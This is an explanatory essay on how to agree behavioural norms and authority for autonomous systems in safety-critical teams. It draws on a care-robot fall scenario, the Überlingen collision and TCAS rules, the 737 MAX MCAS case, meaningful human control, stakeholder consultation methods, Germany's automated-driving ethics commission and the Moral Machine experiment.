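# Agreeing How Autonomous Systems Should Behave in Safety-Critical Human-Machine Teams

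## What a behavioural norm is and why it has to be agreed

A behavioural norm is a shared standard for what a system should, may or must not do in a given situation. People constantly hold one another to such standards, most of them unwritten. Designers of robots, vehicles, aircraft systems and software agents have to be more explicit, because their machines increasingly work beside people, a wrong action can injure or kill, and nobody can assume that a machine has learned the unwritten norms.

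Suppose a care robot in the home of an older person who lives alone detects the person on the floor and asks whether to call for emergency help. The person refuses. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) works through a nearly identical case. Its example is ALMI, a prototype robot that has an arm, helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and watches for falls.

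People disagree about what the robot should do after it detects a fall. An engineer may think it should call for help automatically, because people will remember a missed emergency. A lawyer sees conflicting duties, since English regulations require care services to protect a person's autonomy and independence, as Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) note in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, while the duty of care favours getting help. A carer worries that the person could lie on the floor for hours. The person who fell wants to get up alone, or dreads hospital, and thinks that should settle the matter.

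This case is realistic. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90, most of them in Cambridge, for a year and recorded 265 falls. In 141 of those falls, the person was alone, could not get up, and had some kind of call alarm. In 113 of the 141 (80%), the person did not use it to get help. Not all of these were refusals, because some people could not reach the alarm and others were severely cognitively impaired. But some people chose not to call for help. One woman was wearing her alarm and did not use it "for fear of being taken into hospital". Another participant was annoyed at having to have help and eventually got up unaided.

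Evidence also supports the carer's worry. Of the 66 people who fell, 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once, and 12 of those 20 had a fall-related hospital admission during the year, an outcome some people hope to avoid by refusing. The time on the floor may not have caused these admissions, since a bad injury can also be the reason someone stays down. The 2023 review *Concept of the term long lie* lists dehydration, muscle breakdown and infection among the physical effects, and a lasting fear of falling among the psychological ones.

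Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, put a similar dispute to 123 older people, informal carers and paid carers, in 21 focus groups across France, the Netherlands and the UK. In one scenario, a man called Louis resists his family's attempts to have his robot alert them when he falls. Participants tended to agree that autonomy often comes before other values, except, in certain cases, safety. A fall may be one of those cases, so this rough ranking may not settle whether Louis's robot should alert his family. Older people and caregivers also differ on who should control the robot. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots* (2023), older participants rated control over the robot, and the ability to switch it off for privacy, higher than caregivers did.

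### From a principle to a checkable instruction

The care robot is an autonomous system, meaning a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. The boundary between autonomy and remote control is blurred. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, mention robots that plan their own path towards a goal set by a remote controller. The robot, the resident and the carers who would answer its call form a human-machine team, a group of people and autonomous systems whose actions depend on each other in a shared task. This dependence can be physical. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot that passes a table leg to a person during assembly, where the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure must all be right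 before the robot lets go. Both settings are safety-critical because failure can cause death, injury or serious damage.

Norms for such teams may be legal, social or ethical. Some are written down and others exist only in how people behave, and researchers usually express them as obligations, permissions or prohibitions, as Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Norm mining, identification, and detection*. For example, a care robot must call for help when the smoke alarm sounds, may repeat a question, and must not send camera pictures to the family without consent. Calinescu and colleagues add empathetic and cultural norms, which gives the label SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural).

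A principle is a general value or duty, such as dignity or respect for a person's choices, that does not specify what to do in a particular case. Townsend and colleagues start from dignity in adult care and derive actions as different as using someone's preferred title, keeping personal information confidential, letting people make their own tea, leaving doors open so that they can get about, and helping them into religious dress. Two designers could both accept dignity as a principle and still build robots that behave very differently.

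A rule is specific enough to check. It states what the system does in response to an event, under what conditions and within what time. To turn "respect autonomy" into a rule, someone first has to find something the robot can detect or do that can stand in for autonomy. For the fallen person, Calinescu and colleagues use assent, which the robot can establish by asking and listening. The rule also needs a trigger, a response and a deadline. Roughly, the resulting rule is that when the robot detects a person on the floor, it calls emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. Anyone with a recording and a stopwatch can check whether a robot followed that rule, which they could not do for "respect autonomy".

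Turning a principle into a rule loses some of its meaning. Assent to a phone call is only a small part of what autonomy means, and Townsend and colleagues warn that a set of rules about privacy, for example, may not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. The figure of four minutes is also a choice. An engineer who fills in these details alone is making a decision about someone else's life, quite possibly without noticing.

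A specification is the definitive description of a system that people use to build or check it. It includes the rules as well as the system's functions and the assumptions about its surroundings. Even obvious assumptions have to be stated. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, give the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that tries to generate a controller from that requirement alone reports that no such controller can exist, because nothing in the requirement rules out a wall moving and hitting the robot. The engineer has to add that walls don't move, which a warehouse worker would know without being told.

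### Why ordinary safety requirements leave the question open

Safety engineers decide what a machine must not do by listing the hazards, estimating the risks and deriving requirements that keep the risks down. Farrell and colleagues describe this method for a drone that inspects underground mines, where the hazards include flying too close to surfaces, collisions and, at worst, fire or explosion. The method suits the drone well, but for the fallen person it would probably favour calling for help every time, because a long wait on the floor is a recognisable harm, while being overruled in one's own home is not usually listed as a hazard.

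The method also relies on people to fill in what the requirements leave out. A human carer who helps someone dress asks permission first, closes the curtains and makes sure the room is warm enough, and Townsend and colleagues treat these things as part of what caring means. A requirement that the robot must not injure the person while dressing them covers none of these things. *Safe AI* (2022) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. It attributes the gap to complicated systems, complicated surroundings, and the transfer of decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement. Better sensors might help with the first two causes, but not with the third.

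*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* is an early statement of why existing rules for people, such as those for drivers, are not enough for autonomous systems. Psychologists, sociologists and engineers wrote it together after a September 2021 workshop in a British research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, as it stood in 2022, told drivers who had overtaken to return to the left-hand side promptly, but not to "cut in". Neither instruction includes a number. How promptly a driver can return, and how close counts as cutting in, depend on speed, weather and the other car. Learner drivers spend much of their training on special cases like this. The driving test partly checks that they have come to interpret the rules in the same way, but a vehicle's software gets no equivalent training unless someone designs it.

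Under the Code, drivers should also not pull out "so as to cause another driver to slow down". This is harder in a different way, because the vehicle's compliance depends on the other driver, who might brake out of caution, speed up, or not be looking. To write a checkable rule, engineers have to assume some limits on what other drivers will do. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that the safety of the whole system is in question when a real driver goes outside those limits.

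Even if engineers solved both problems and the vehicle followed every written rule, people might still not want it on their streets. Abeywickrama and colleagues imagine an automated vehicle at a busy market square, where people wander slowly across the road and pay little attention to traffic. The safest choice is to wait until the way is completely clear, but on a market day the vehicle could then hardly move. Creeping forward, as an assertive driver would, gets the vehicle through but accepts some risk to the pedestrians. How much creeping is reasonable depends on unwritten local custom. The example shows that a vehicle can satisfy the safety rule perfectly and still be useless or hold up everyone behind it, although a thought experiment can't show how often such trade-offs come up in practice.

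People sometimes even expect a rule to be broken. Fisher and colleagues mention driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash, which many would call good driving. But they also report that the law does not always allow such exceptions. In Germany, at the time they wrote, drivers could not legally break the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation. A designer who wants a vehicle's behaviour to be both socially and legally acceptable has to know which exceptions people accept and whether the law allows them.

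Machines could instead learn norms by observation. Alcaraz and colleagues found 35 studies of ways to do this, and argue, surely rightly, that nobody can write out every norm for a large and changing environment. But one common method counts how often a behaviour occurs and treats it as a possible norm once the count passes a threshold. This method would yield, from the falls that Fleming and Brayne recorded, the norm that a person stuck on the floor does not call for help. Other methods look at sanctions or extract norms from text, which gets closer to what people approve of. Even so, what people do among themselves is weak evidence of what they would accept from a robot, so somebody ought to ask them about any decision that could lead to a death.

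*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) objects that when pre-selected experts or stakeholders choose a robot's norms, the robot may impose on people what an authority has decided is good for them. For example, a committee could agree unanimously that the robot should always call, and the fallen person would still have a complaint. This seems a strong argument against agreements that leave out the people who will live with the robot, but a weaker one against agreement itself, because a robot cannot operate without norms. It will either call or not call, and if nobody has discussed which it should do, it will follow a programmer's default.

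Passing the decision to the machine does not help either. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025), a care robot faces a similar conflict over medication, and people make the choice while the robot only carries it out. The 2022 work on deriving rules from principles gives a good reason for this. If a machine answered a moral question, people who disagreed about it would go on disagreeing, but about whether the machine was entitled to answer. The same work does not promise that discussion will produce consensus. Discussion can expose a deeper disagreement than anyone had expected, and some conflicts may never go away. A fair process can still produce a decision that the losing side has reason to treat as legitimate.

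### What a certifier needs

Disagreement becomes a practical obstacle when someone seeks certification for the system. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised independent body, usually a regulator, that a system meets the requirements for use. The company that makes or operates the system typically applies and supplies evidence such as test results, simulations and mathematical analysis of the software. This evidence is often organised into an assurance case, a structured argument that a stated claim about the system is true.

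Fisher and colleagues distinguish certification from the regulations and standards behind it. Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that a recognised authority sets for safe design and operation. Standards, which panels of experts usually write, give guidance on how to prove compliance. Certification is the finding that a system complies, and Fisher and colleagues describe it as a legal assessment more than a scientific one. Unlike a scientist studying how a robot behaves, a certifier can't begin without a view on how it should behave.

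Suppose a manufacturer submits records of a thousand simulated falls. In every one, the robot called for help promptly if the person agreed and never called if the person refused. This is a perfect result if the norm is that a conscious person's refusal stands, but if the norm is that every fall leads to a call, the robot failed each time a person refused. The certifier could not determine which norm applies by running more tests.

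The reasons for an action can also matter. Fisher and colleagues contrast two speeding cars. One has the wrong speed limit stored, and the other speeds because that looked like the only way to avoid an accident. A speed log would look the same for both, but the first car has a fault to repair, while the second raises the question of whether anyone had agreed to that exception.

In 2020 Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards covered autonomy barely or not at all, and that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that checking tools could use. Methods have since improved. Calinescu and colleagues now describe a full process for getting from principles to verified rules, in which failing to settle the requirements can be a reason to cancel the project. But Farrell and colleagues still call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved, and note that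 nearly every verification technique needs a specification to start from.

The work therefore begins by establishing who has authority in the team and who takes part in deciding how the machine should behave. Those taking part then turn principles into rules, settle the conflicts between them, set numerical limits, and record what they agreed and why. Engineers can check the system and certifiers can judge it only after this is done, and some of the norms will need revising after experience in service.

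## Deciding who has authority in the team

The care robot's rule about falls makes an exception when the person does not agree to a call. An unconscious person cannot agree, so a robot that followed the rule literally would leave them on the floor. The rule covers people who refuse, but nobody has decided how the robot should treat someone who does not respond.

To avoid gaps like this, the team's designers first list its joint tasks. For each task, they write down who decides, who may override the decision, when control passes between human and machine (a handover), what each must tell the other, and what happens if the person does not respond. Saying that the human is in charge does not settle these details. Captains have long been in charge of aircraft, and people have still died because nobody had settled details like these.

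### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 freighter near Überlingen in southern Germany. Everyone on the Tupolev and both freighter pilots died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute almost second by second.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks other aircraft by their transponders. It first gives a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew to a nearby aircraft. If the danger persists, it gives a resolution advisory, a spoken command to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so one commands a climb and the other a descent. The pilots must then start flying the manoeuvre by hand within five seconds.

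A controller in Zurich was responsible for the two aircraft, which were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. He was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations on two radio frequencies and trying to phone an airport about a late Airbus. Maintenance had shut down the main telephone lines and removed the visual conflict warning from his radar. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone. BFU calculated that he had to order a descent by 21:33:49 to keep the aircraft properly apart, but he gave the order a minute after that.

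By then, both TCAS units had given traffic advisories. The Tupolev's crew began descending at once. At 21:34:56, just as the controller finished speaking, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed. In the Tupolev, a copilot who had no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that the system was commanding a climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller, who had heard no acknowledgement, then repeated his order to descend, which ended the discussion. He also gave the wrong position for the other aircraft, so the instructor probably searched the wrong part of the sky.

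Both aircraft were now descending at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in height. TCAS could reverse its commands only once the height difference had passed 100 feet, so it did not reverse them. The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" 23 seconds after the advisory, once the frequency was free. The controller missed the report, partly because the Airbus crew was calling on his other frequency. The two descending aircraft collided at 21:35:32.

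The Tupolev was then about 1,100 feet below its cruising height, so the Boeing would probably have passed safely overhead if it had ignored TCAS and stayed level. The aircraft would also have missed each other if the Tupolev had obeyed TCAS. Either authority would probably have worked if both crews had followed the same one.

### The old rule and the revised one

Before the collision, the norm for a crew and a controller amounted roughly to these rules:

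- When the controller gives an instruction, the crew carries it out.
- When TCAS gives a resolution advisory, the crew uses it as help, and the captain chooses the action by best judgement.
- The crew does not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory.
- When the crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller stops changing the aircraft's path.

Each rule is sensible alone, but the rules conflict when the controller orders a descent and TCAS commands a climb. Together they require the crew to descend, forbid it to descend, and allow it to use its judgement. The reporting rule would have stopped the controller from repeating his order, but only after he had heard a report, and no equipment sent the advisory to the ground automatically.

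The rules were also scattered across several documents. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, had put its warning against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory in an annex that mainly covers technical specifications. The Tupolev's manual prohibited such manoeuvres outright, but elsewhere it described the controller's instructions as among the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. In training objectives sent to governments in 1997, ICAO had stated that pilots should follow the advisory if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, but the main operating procedures for pilots did not include this rule.

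BFU listed the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre, which was opposite to the TCAS instruction, as an immediate cause. But it also found the instructor's decision understandable from his point of view, and listed incomplete and partly contradictory regulations as a systemic cause. None of the Tupolev's pilots had practised with TCAS in a simulator. The same kind of conflict had arisen in 2001, when two Japanese airliners nearly collided. According to the aviation blog MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, Japan also asked ICAO to give TCAS priority in its report on that case, published eleven days after the German collision.

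ICAO changed its regulations in November 2003, by MiGFlug's account. The current British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, comes down to this:

- When TCAS gives a resolution advisory, the crew follows it immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft's safety.
- The crew never manoeuvres in the opposite direction to an advisory.
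- The crew tells the controller as soon as its workload allows, if the advisory requires it to depart from an instruction.
- When the crew reports an advisory, the controller does not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports "clear of conflict".

The draft revision to ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* makes the "unless" more precise by ranking stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings above TCAS. It also keeps the old sentence about the captain's best judgement and full authority, which leaves some room for argument. The European regulator, EASA, has since warned that crews may read some manuals as allowing them to disregard an advisory because of what they can see.

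Pilots still often don't do what the rule requires. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) checked pilots' responses against radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. Their shorter account, *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski), covers nine million flight hours and classes only 38% of advisories as followed. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but even then crews had not flown almost a third correctly. When EUROCONTROL (the European air traffic organisation) and the airline association IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots, only 15% of advisories were reported as not followed, mainly because pilots could see the other aircraft. Radar is probably the better guide to what the aircraft did, though it can't show why. FlightGlobal reported that the radar study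 could not directly determine whether poor compliance had made flying less safe.

So a clear rule did not guarantee that crews would follow it. Two remedies are to train crews and to automate more of the task. Airbus, for example, has a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director to help crews fly the advisory.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX analysis assumed about pilots

The crew at Überlingen had too many rules, whereas the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a rule about pilots that the pilots had little chance to know about. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

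The aircraft had a new software function, MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when the nose seemed too high relative to the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had considered unwanted MCAS activation during certification. The norm it assumed was roughly that when the tail moves without a command, the crew recognises this, counters it with the normal controls, and if necessary switches off the electric trim that moves the tail. Boeing expected a reaction within about four seconds. The norm did not require the crew to know that MCAS existed, and the pilots' manuals did not explain it.

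*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) examined how Boeing had tested this assumption. Its simulator sessions with pilots had reproduced the tail's movement but not the sensor fault that caused it. In the real flights, that fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about unreliable speed and altitude, so the pilots had to find one problem among several, which the tests had never required. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the assumptions about crew response had followed industry guidelines but were wrong. A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic.

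The expected response was possible. On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, a different crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, met the same fault and switched off the electric trim. But a safety case that relies on pilots needs evidence about what ordinary crews will do, and one success doesn't provide it. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the electric trim, but they could not move the tail with the manual wheel while the aircraft was flying very fast, and they turned the electric trim back on.

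The US Federal Aviation Administration let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS, the software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Pilots must also complete simulator training. A US law passed that December requires manufacturers to disclose to the regulator any system that operates safety-critical functions without a pilot's command.

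### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" around 2013 in debates about autonomous weapons. It argued that a person who presses a button without understanding what will follow is not really in control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turned the idea into two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The "tracing" condition requires that its actions be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

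On this account, a person can have meaningful control without making the final decision at the time. The revised TCAS rule is arguably an example. People weighed the matter in advance and took the choice away from the crew, who, in BFU's view, have no better basis for a decision than TCAS. By contrast, the 737 MAX pilots had the formal authority to switch off the trim but lacked the knowledge, and perhaps the time, to use it.

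The obvious objection is that an engineer can't build or test "responds to relevant moral reasons". Whose reasons count, and how would a test show that the system had responded to them? Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), who are sympathetic to the idea, concede in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* that designers had no clear requirements to work from. Their reply is to propose four properties, each of which an engineer could turn into something observable:

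- People have set explicit moral as well as technical limits on where the system may act. Testers can put it outside those limits and see whether it stops or hands over.
- The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other. Testers can pause a simulation and ask the operator what the system is doing and what it will do next.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system. Testers can trigger a realistic fault, with all its alarms, and time ordinary operators.
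- The machine's actions link back to people who know that they are responsible. An auditor can check whether the records name whoever approved each rule.

The third property would have exposed the weakness in the 737 MAX analysis. However, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues discussed the properties only through two scenarios, automated vehicles and hiring software, and did not show that applying them makes systems safer. The properties also don't specify how quickly an ordinary person can take over, a question researchers partly address with numerical models of human drivers. Much of this is good human-factors engineering, but the concept adds a reason to reject a design in which the person officially in charge can't do the job.

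### Methods for finding team requirements

Designers who fill in an authority list from memory will probably miss things. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist. It draws 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and papers, chosen from 72 candidates. Two researchers worked through each source independently and initially agreed on 87% of what to extract. The taxonomy builds on a NASA standard and sorts the requirements into six broad categories and 21 narrower ones, such as notifying the operator of mode changes, delineating responsibility, and override and shut-down.

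Five specialists from universities, robotics companies and a space agency found the checklist coherent and practical. The researchers then collected 448 new requirements from 19 other sources in six fields, including healthcare and defence, and could place 412 (92%) in the existing narrow categories. The other 36 fitted only a broad category. This shows that the categories cover what people write down, but not that using the checklist helps teams write better requirements. The sources were also all in English and relied largely on Western standards.

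Few of the 448 new requirements covered the moments when authority changes hands, which may be the most useful finding. Four concerned override and shut-down, three concerned starting or restarting the system, and one concerned recovery from failure. These counts can mislead, since one good override requirement may be enough for a system, but Mavridou and colleagues regard the shortage as a real gap. They also found no case studies with ethical requirements, so a team using the checklist would not have been prompted to consider the fallen person's refusal. Their experts questioned the assumption that control flows mainly from human to robot, and pointed to emergencies in which the machine may need to overrule the person temporarily.

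A checklist can't show what a particular failure would do to a particular team. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to work this out while a system is still on paper:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes, each as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.
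2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Ask standard questions at each point. Could the person misuse or ignore the output? Is the output accurate, and does it stay stable when the input changes slightly?
4. Rewrite the general failures as specific ones for this system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical assistant that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. One failure is that the controller can't understand a recommendation in time, perhaps because the traffic data is unusual or the sequence keeps changing. If this happens often enough, the controller may ignore the assistant or accept its advice without understanding it. Their method is a plausible way to organise the questions, but they report no trial with real designers or operators, so there is no evidence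 yet that it finds more problems than an experienced safety engineer would.

### An authority table for collision avoidance

The table below covers a flight crew, TCAS and a controller under the revised rule. It draws on the duties in the UK CAA's text, the ranking of alerts in ICAO's revision and the BFU's technical description. The entries on the radio report are the weakest, because the controller stops being responsible for separation as soon as the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, which may be before the controller knows. Until the crew calls, the controller can still give a contrary order in good faith, as happened in 2002.

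| Joint task | Who decides | Who may override | When control passes | What each side tells the other | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep aircraft apart in normal flight | Controller | Crew, when following a resolution advisory or averting a collision | When the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, or the crew reports one | Controller gives instructions; crew acknowledges them | Controller repeats the instruction |
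| Prepare for a possible conflict | Crew, which must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone | Controller may still give instructions | It does not pass | TCAS announces traffic and displays its position | TCAS gives a resolution advisory if the danger persists |
| Avoid an imminent collision | TCAS chooses climb or descent; crew flies it | Crew, only if compliance would endanger the aircraft; stall, windshear and ground warnings come first | At the resolution advisory; crew starts the manoeuvre within five seconds | TCAS speaks the command and shows the required rate | TCAS may strengthen or reverse the command, but cannot fly the aircraft itself |
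| Tell the controller about the advisory | Crew, as soon as workload allows | Nobody | Once the crew reports, the controller stops changing the aircraft's path | Crew reports the advisory; controller may pass on traffic information | Controller may unknowingly give a contrary order; the rule has no fallback |
| Return to normal control | Crew, once the conflict is over | Controller may issue a new clearance | When the controller acknowledges that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or the crew acknowledges a new one | TCAS announces "clear of conflict"; crew tells the controller | Responsibility does not return to the controller; the rule sets no deadline |

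## Choosing who takes part and how they reach a decision

The quality of a norm depends partly on who helps to write it. For example, a working controller would probably spot the gap in the rule about radio reports sooner than an engineer who understands TCAS thoroughly.

A stakeholder is anyone who uses, builds, regulates, works with or is affected by a system. For a care robot, Townsend and colleagues list users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups, developers, designers, ethicists, lawyers, community leaders and members of the public. Few projects can invite all of them. One way to choose is to ask what the group would get wrong without each kind of person.

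People exposed to the risk know about harms that hazard lists leave out, such as being overruled at home. Bystanders are the easiest to forget because they neither buy the system nor agree to its use. People who work with the system know what happens on an ordinary shift, which a test pilot may not know.

People with legal duties, such as the care provider and the manufacturer, know which options are unlawful and will be held responsible for the result. Without them, a group can agree on a rule that is illegal to adopt. People with technical knowledge know what the machine can detect, and a group that lacks them might write "call if the person is confused" for a robot that cannot recognise confusion.

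One person can sometimes fill two of these roles, but carers can't reliably speak for residents, who tend to care more about controlling the robot. Staff opinion also depends on the task, so asking staff whether they accept "care robots" would miss important differences. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), health-care workers expected less of robots that help patients into bed than of robots that deliver supplies or monitor vital signs. But they rated the monitoring robots lower on ethical grounds than robots that deliver supplies or help people move about.

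### Six ways to consult people

The table compares six common formats. The costs are rough, since any of these can be done cheaply and badly.

| Format | How it runs | Cost | What it can show | Who can dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert workshop | Specialists, ideally with some users, work through cases together for a day or more | Low: mostly people's time | Missing cases; wording that engineers can use | Senior or fluent people; whoever wrote the first draft |
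| Standards committee | Nominated members draft and redraft until no serious objection remains | High: often years of meetings | What an industry can build and will accept | Large firms that can spare staff |
| Delphi survey | Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again | Moderate: weeks or months of organising | Where expert judgement converges, and how much spread remains | The organiser, who picks the panel and words the questions |
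| Citizens' jury | A dozen or more randomly selected people question witnesses and deliberate for several days | High per person: recruitment, payment, facilitation | What ordinary people think after hearing evidence, and why | Whoever selects the witnesses; confident jurors |
| Open consultation | An authority publishes a draft and anyone may comment | Low to collect, more to analyse | Objections the drafters missed, but not how many people share them | Organised campaigns; people with spare time |
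| Large opinion experiment | Many people choose between constructed cases online | High to build, low per answer | How choices shift with each feature of a case | The designer, who fixes the options; people who enjoy such websites |

Anonymity in a Delphi survey protects a junior nurse from pressure to defer to a famous professor, but it also prevents the nurse from explaining in conversation what happens on night shifts. Answers can also converge because participants are tired of disagreeing. A jury of 20 people can give good reasons for its conclusions but is far too small to estimate national opinion.

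A sensible sequence for the rule about falls might be to interview residents, draft the rule in a workshop, and then publish it for comment. A jury is worth the money if the dispute is about values and the decision will affect many people. The SLEEC methods rely mainly on workshops, while Britain has commissioned public research on self-driving vehicles.

### The German ethics commission

Germany's transport minister gave the question of automated driving to an expert panel, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). It first met in September 2016 and reported the following June. A former constitutional judge chaired its 14 members, who included law professors, philosophers, a bishop, a computer scientist, the heads of a motoring club and a consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They split into five working groups, met five times as a full commission,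 questioned outside experts at a separate meeting, and test-drove experimental vehicles.

They issued 20 rules, including roughly these:

- Authorities license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving.
- When harm is unavoidable, the vehicle accepts damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- The vehicle does not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
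- It is always clear whether the person or the system is responsible for control, and records show who had it.
- In an emergency, the vehicle reaches a safe condition without human help.

The commission had doubts about the rule on property, because hitting a road tanker could cause an oil spill and damaging a power grid could black out a city. It adopted the rule anyway, because it was feasible and would probably reduce harm in most cases. This seems reasonable, since a group that insists on a rule without exceptions is unlikely to reach a decision.

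The members reached less agreement on whether a car may kill one person to save several. They followed a 2006 constitutional court judgment against sacrificing innocent people for other potential victims. But they thought that programming cars to minimise casualties could be justified if it lowered everyone's risk equally, before anyone knew who the victims would be. They compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. They refused to conclude that a car may "offset" one life against others. Some members thought the answer might be different if several people were already in imminent danger, and the commission could not agree. The published rule therefore prohibits offsetting victims but also states that general programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable", a distinction that a programmer would struggle to apply.

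No member came from an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists. The commission still wrote a rule to protect them, which forbids those who create mobility risks to sacrifice people who are not involved. Members from such organisations might have pushed for more attention to everyday driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that choices such as following distance and how to pass a cyclist distribute risk among road users, and matter more than rare dilemmas. The German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the commission's report, according to Traffic Technology Today.

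### The Moral Machine and its critics

Participation can also be open to anyone, rather than limited to 14 experts. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used a public website to collect 39.61 million decisions from over two million people in 233 countries and territories. Each user saw an autonomous car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, for example that three elderly pedestrians die or that three passengers do, and clicked on the one they considered preferable. Each session had 13 of these dilemmas, which varied in nine factors: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve.

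Because several factors changed at once, the researchers estimated the effect of each one averaged over the others. The effect of age, measured as the probability of sparing young characters minus the probability of sparing old ones, was 0.49. If one group is young and the other old, that corresponds to sparing the young about 75% of the time. Users also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, and more lives over fewer. Among the 492,921 people who filled in a survey about themselves, the direction of these preferences was the same across age, gender, income, education, politics and religion.

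Countries differed more, and the researchers found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" cluster of mostly Latin American countries. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

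The strong preference for the young clashes with the German rule against distinguishing by age, but people may not really hold that preference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that the website never let people answer that age should not count. They surveyed 2,352 people in the US and UK and randomly gave some of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. Roughly 80% also chose equal treatment when the choice was between children and elderly people.

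The wording might explain part of this, since the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray therefore asked 843 other Americans about a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most still preferred this (92.6% for gender, for example), but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people obeying the law over those breaking it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) noted in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the new wording had cut support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

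In unpublished data, 585,531 users had also set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. They chose equality more often than any other position for gender, fitness and social status, but still favoured the young for age. Each slider started at the position suggested by the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices, although the pattern was similar among people who moved each slider. So on reflection, people seem to think a car should ignore status and gender, while their view on age seems to depend on how they are asked.

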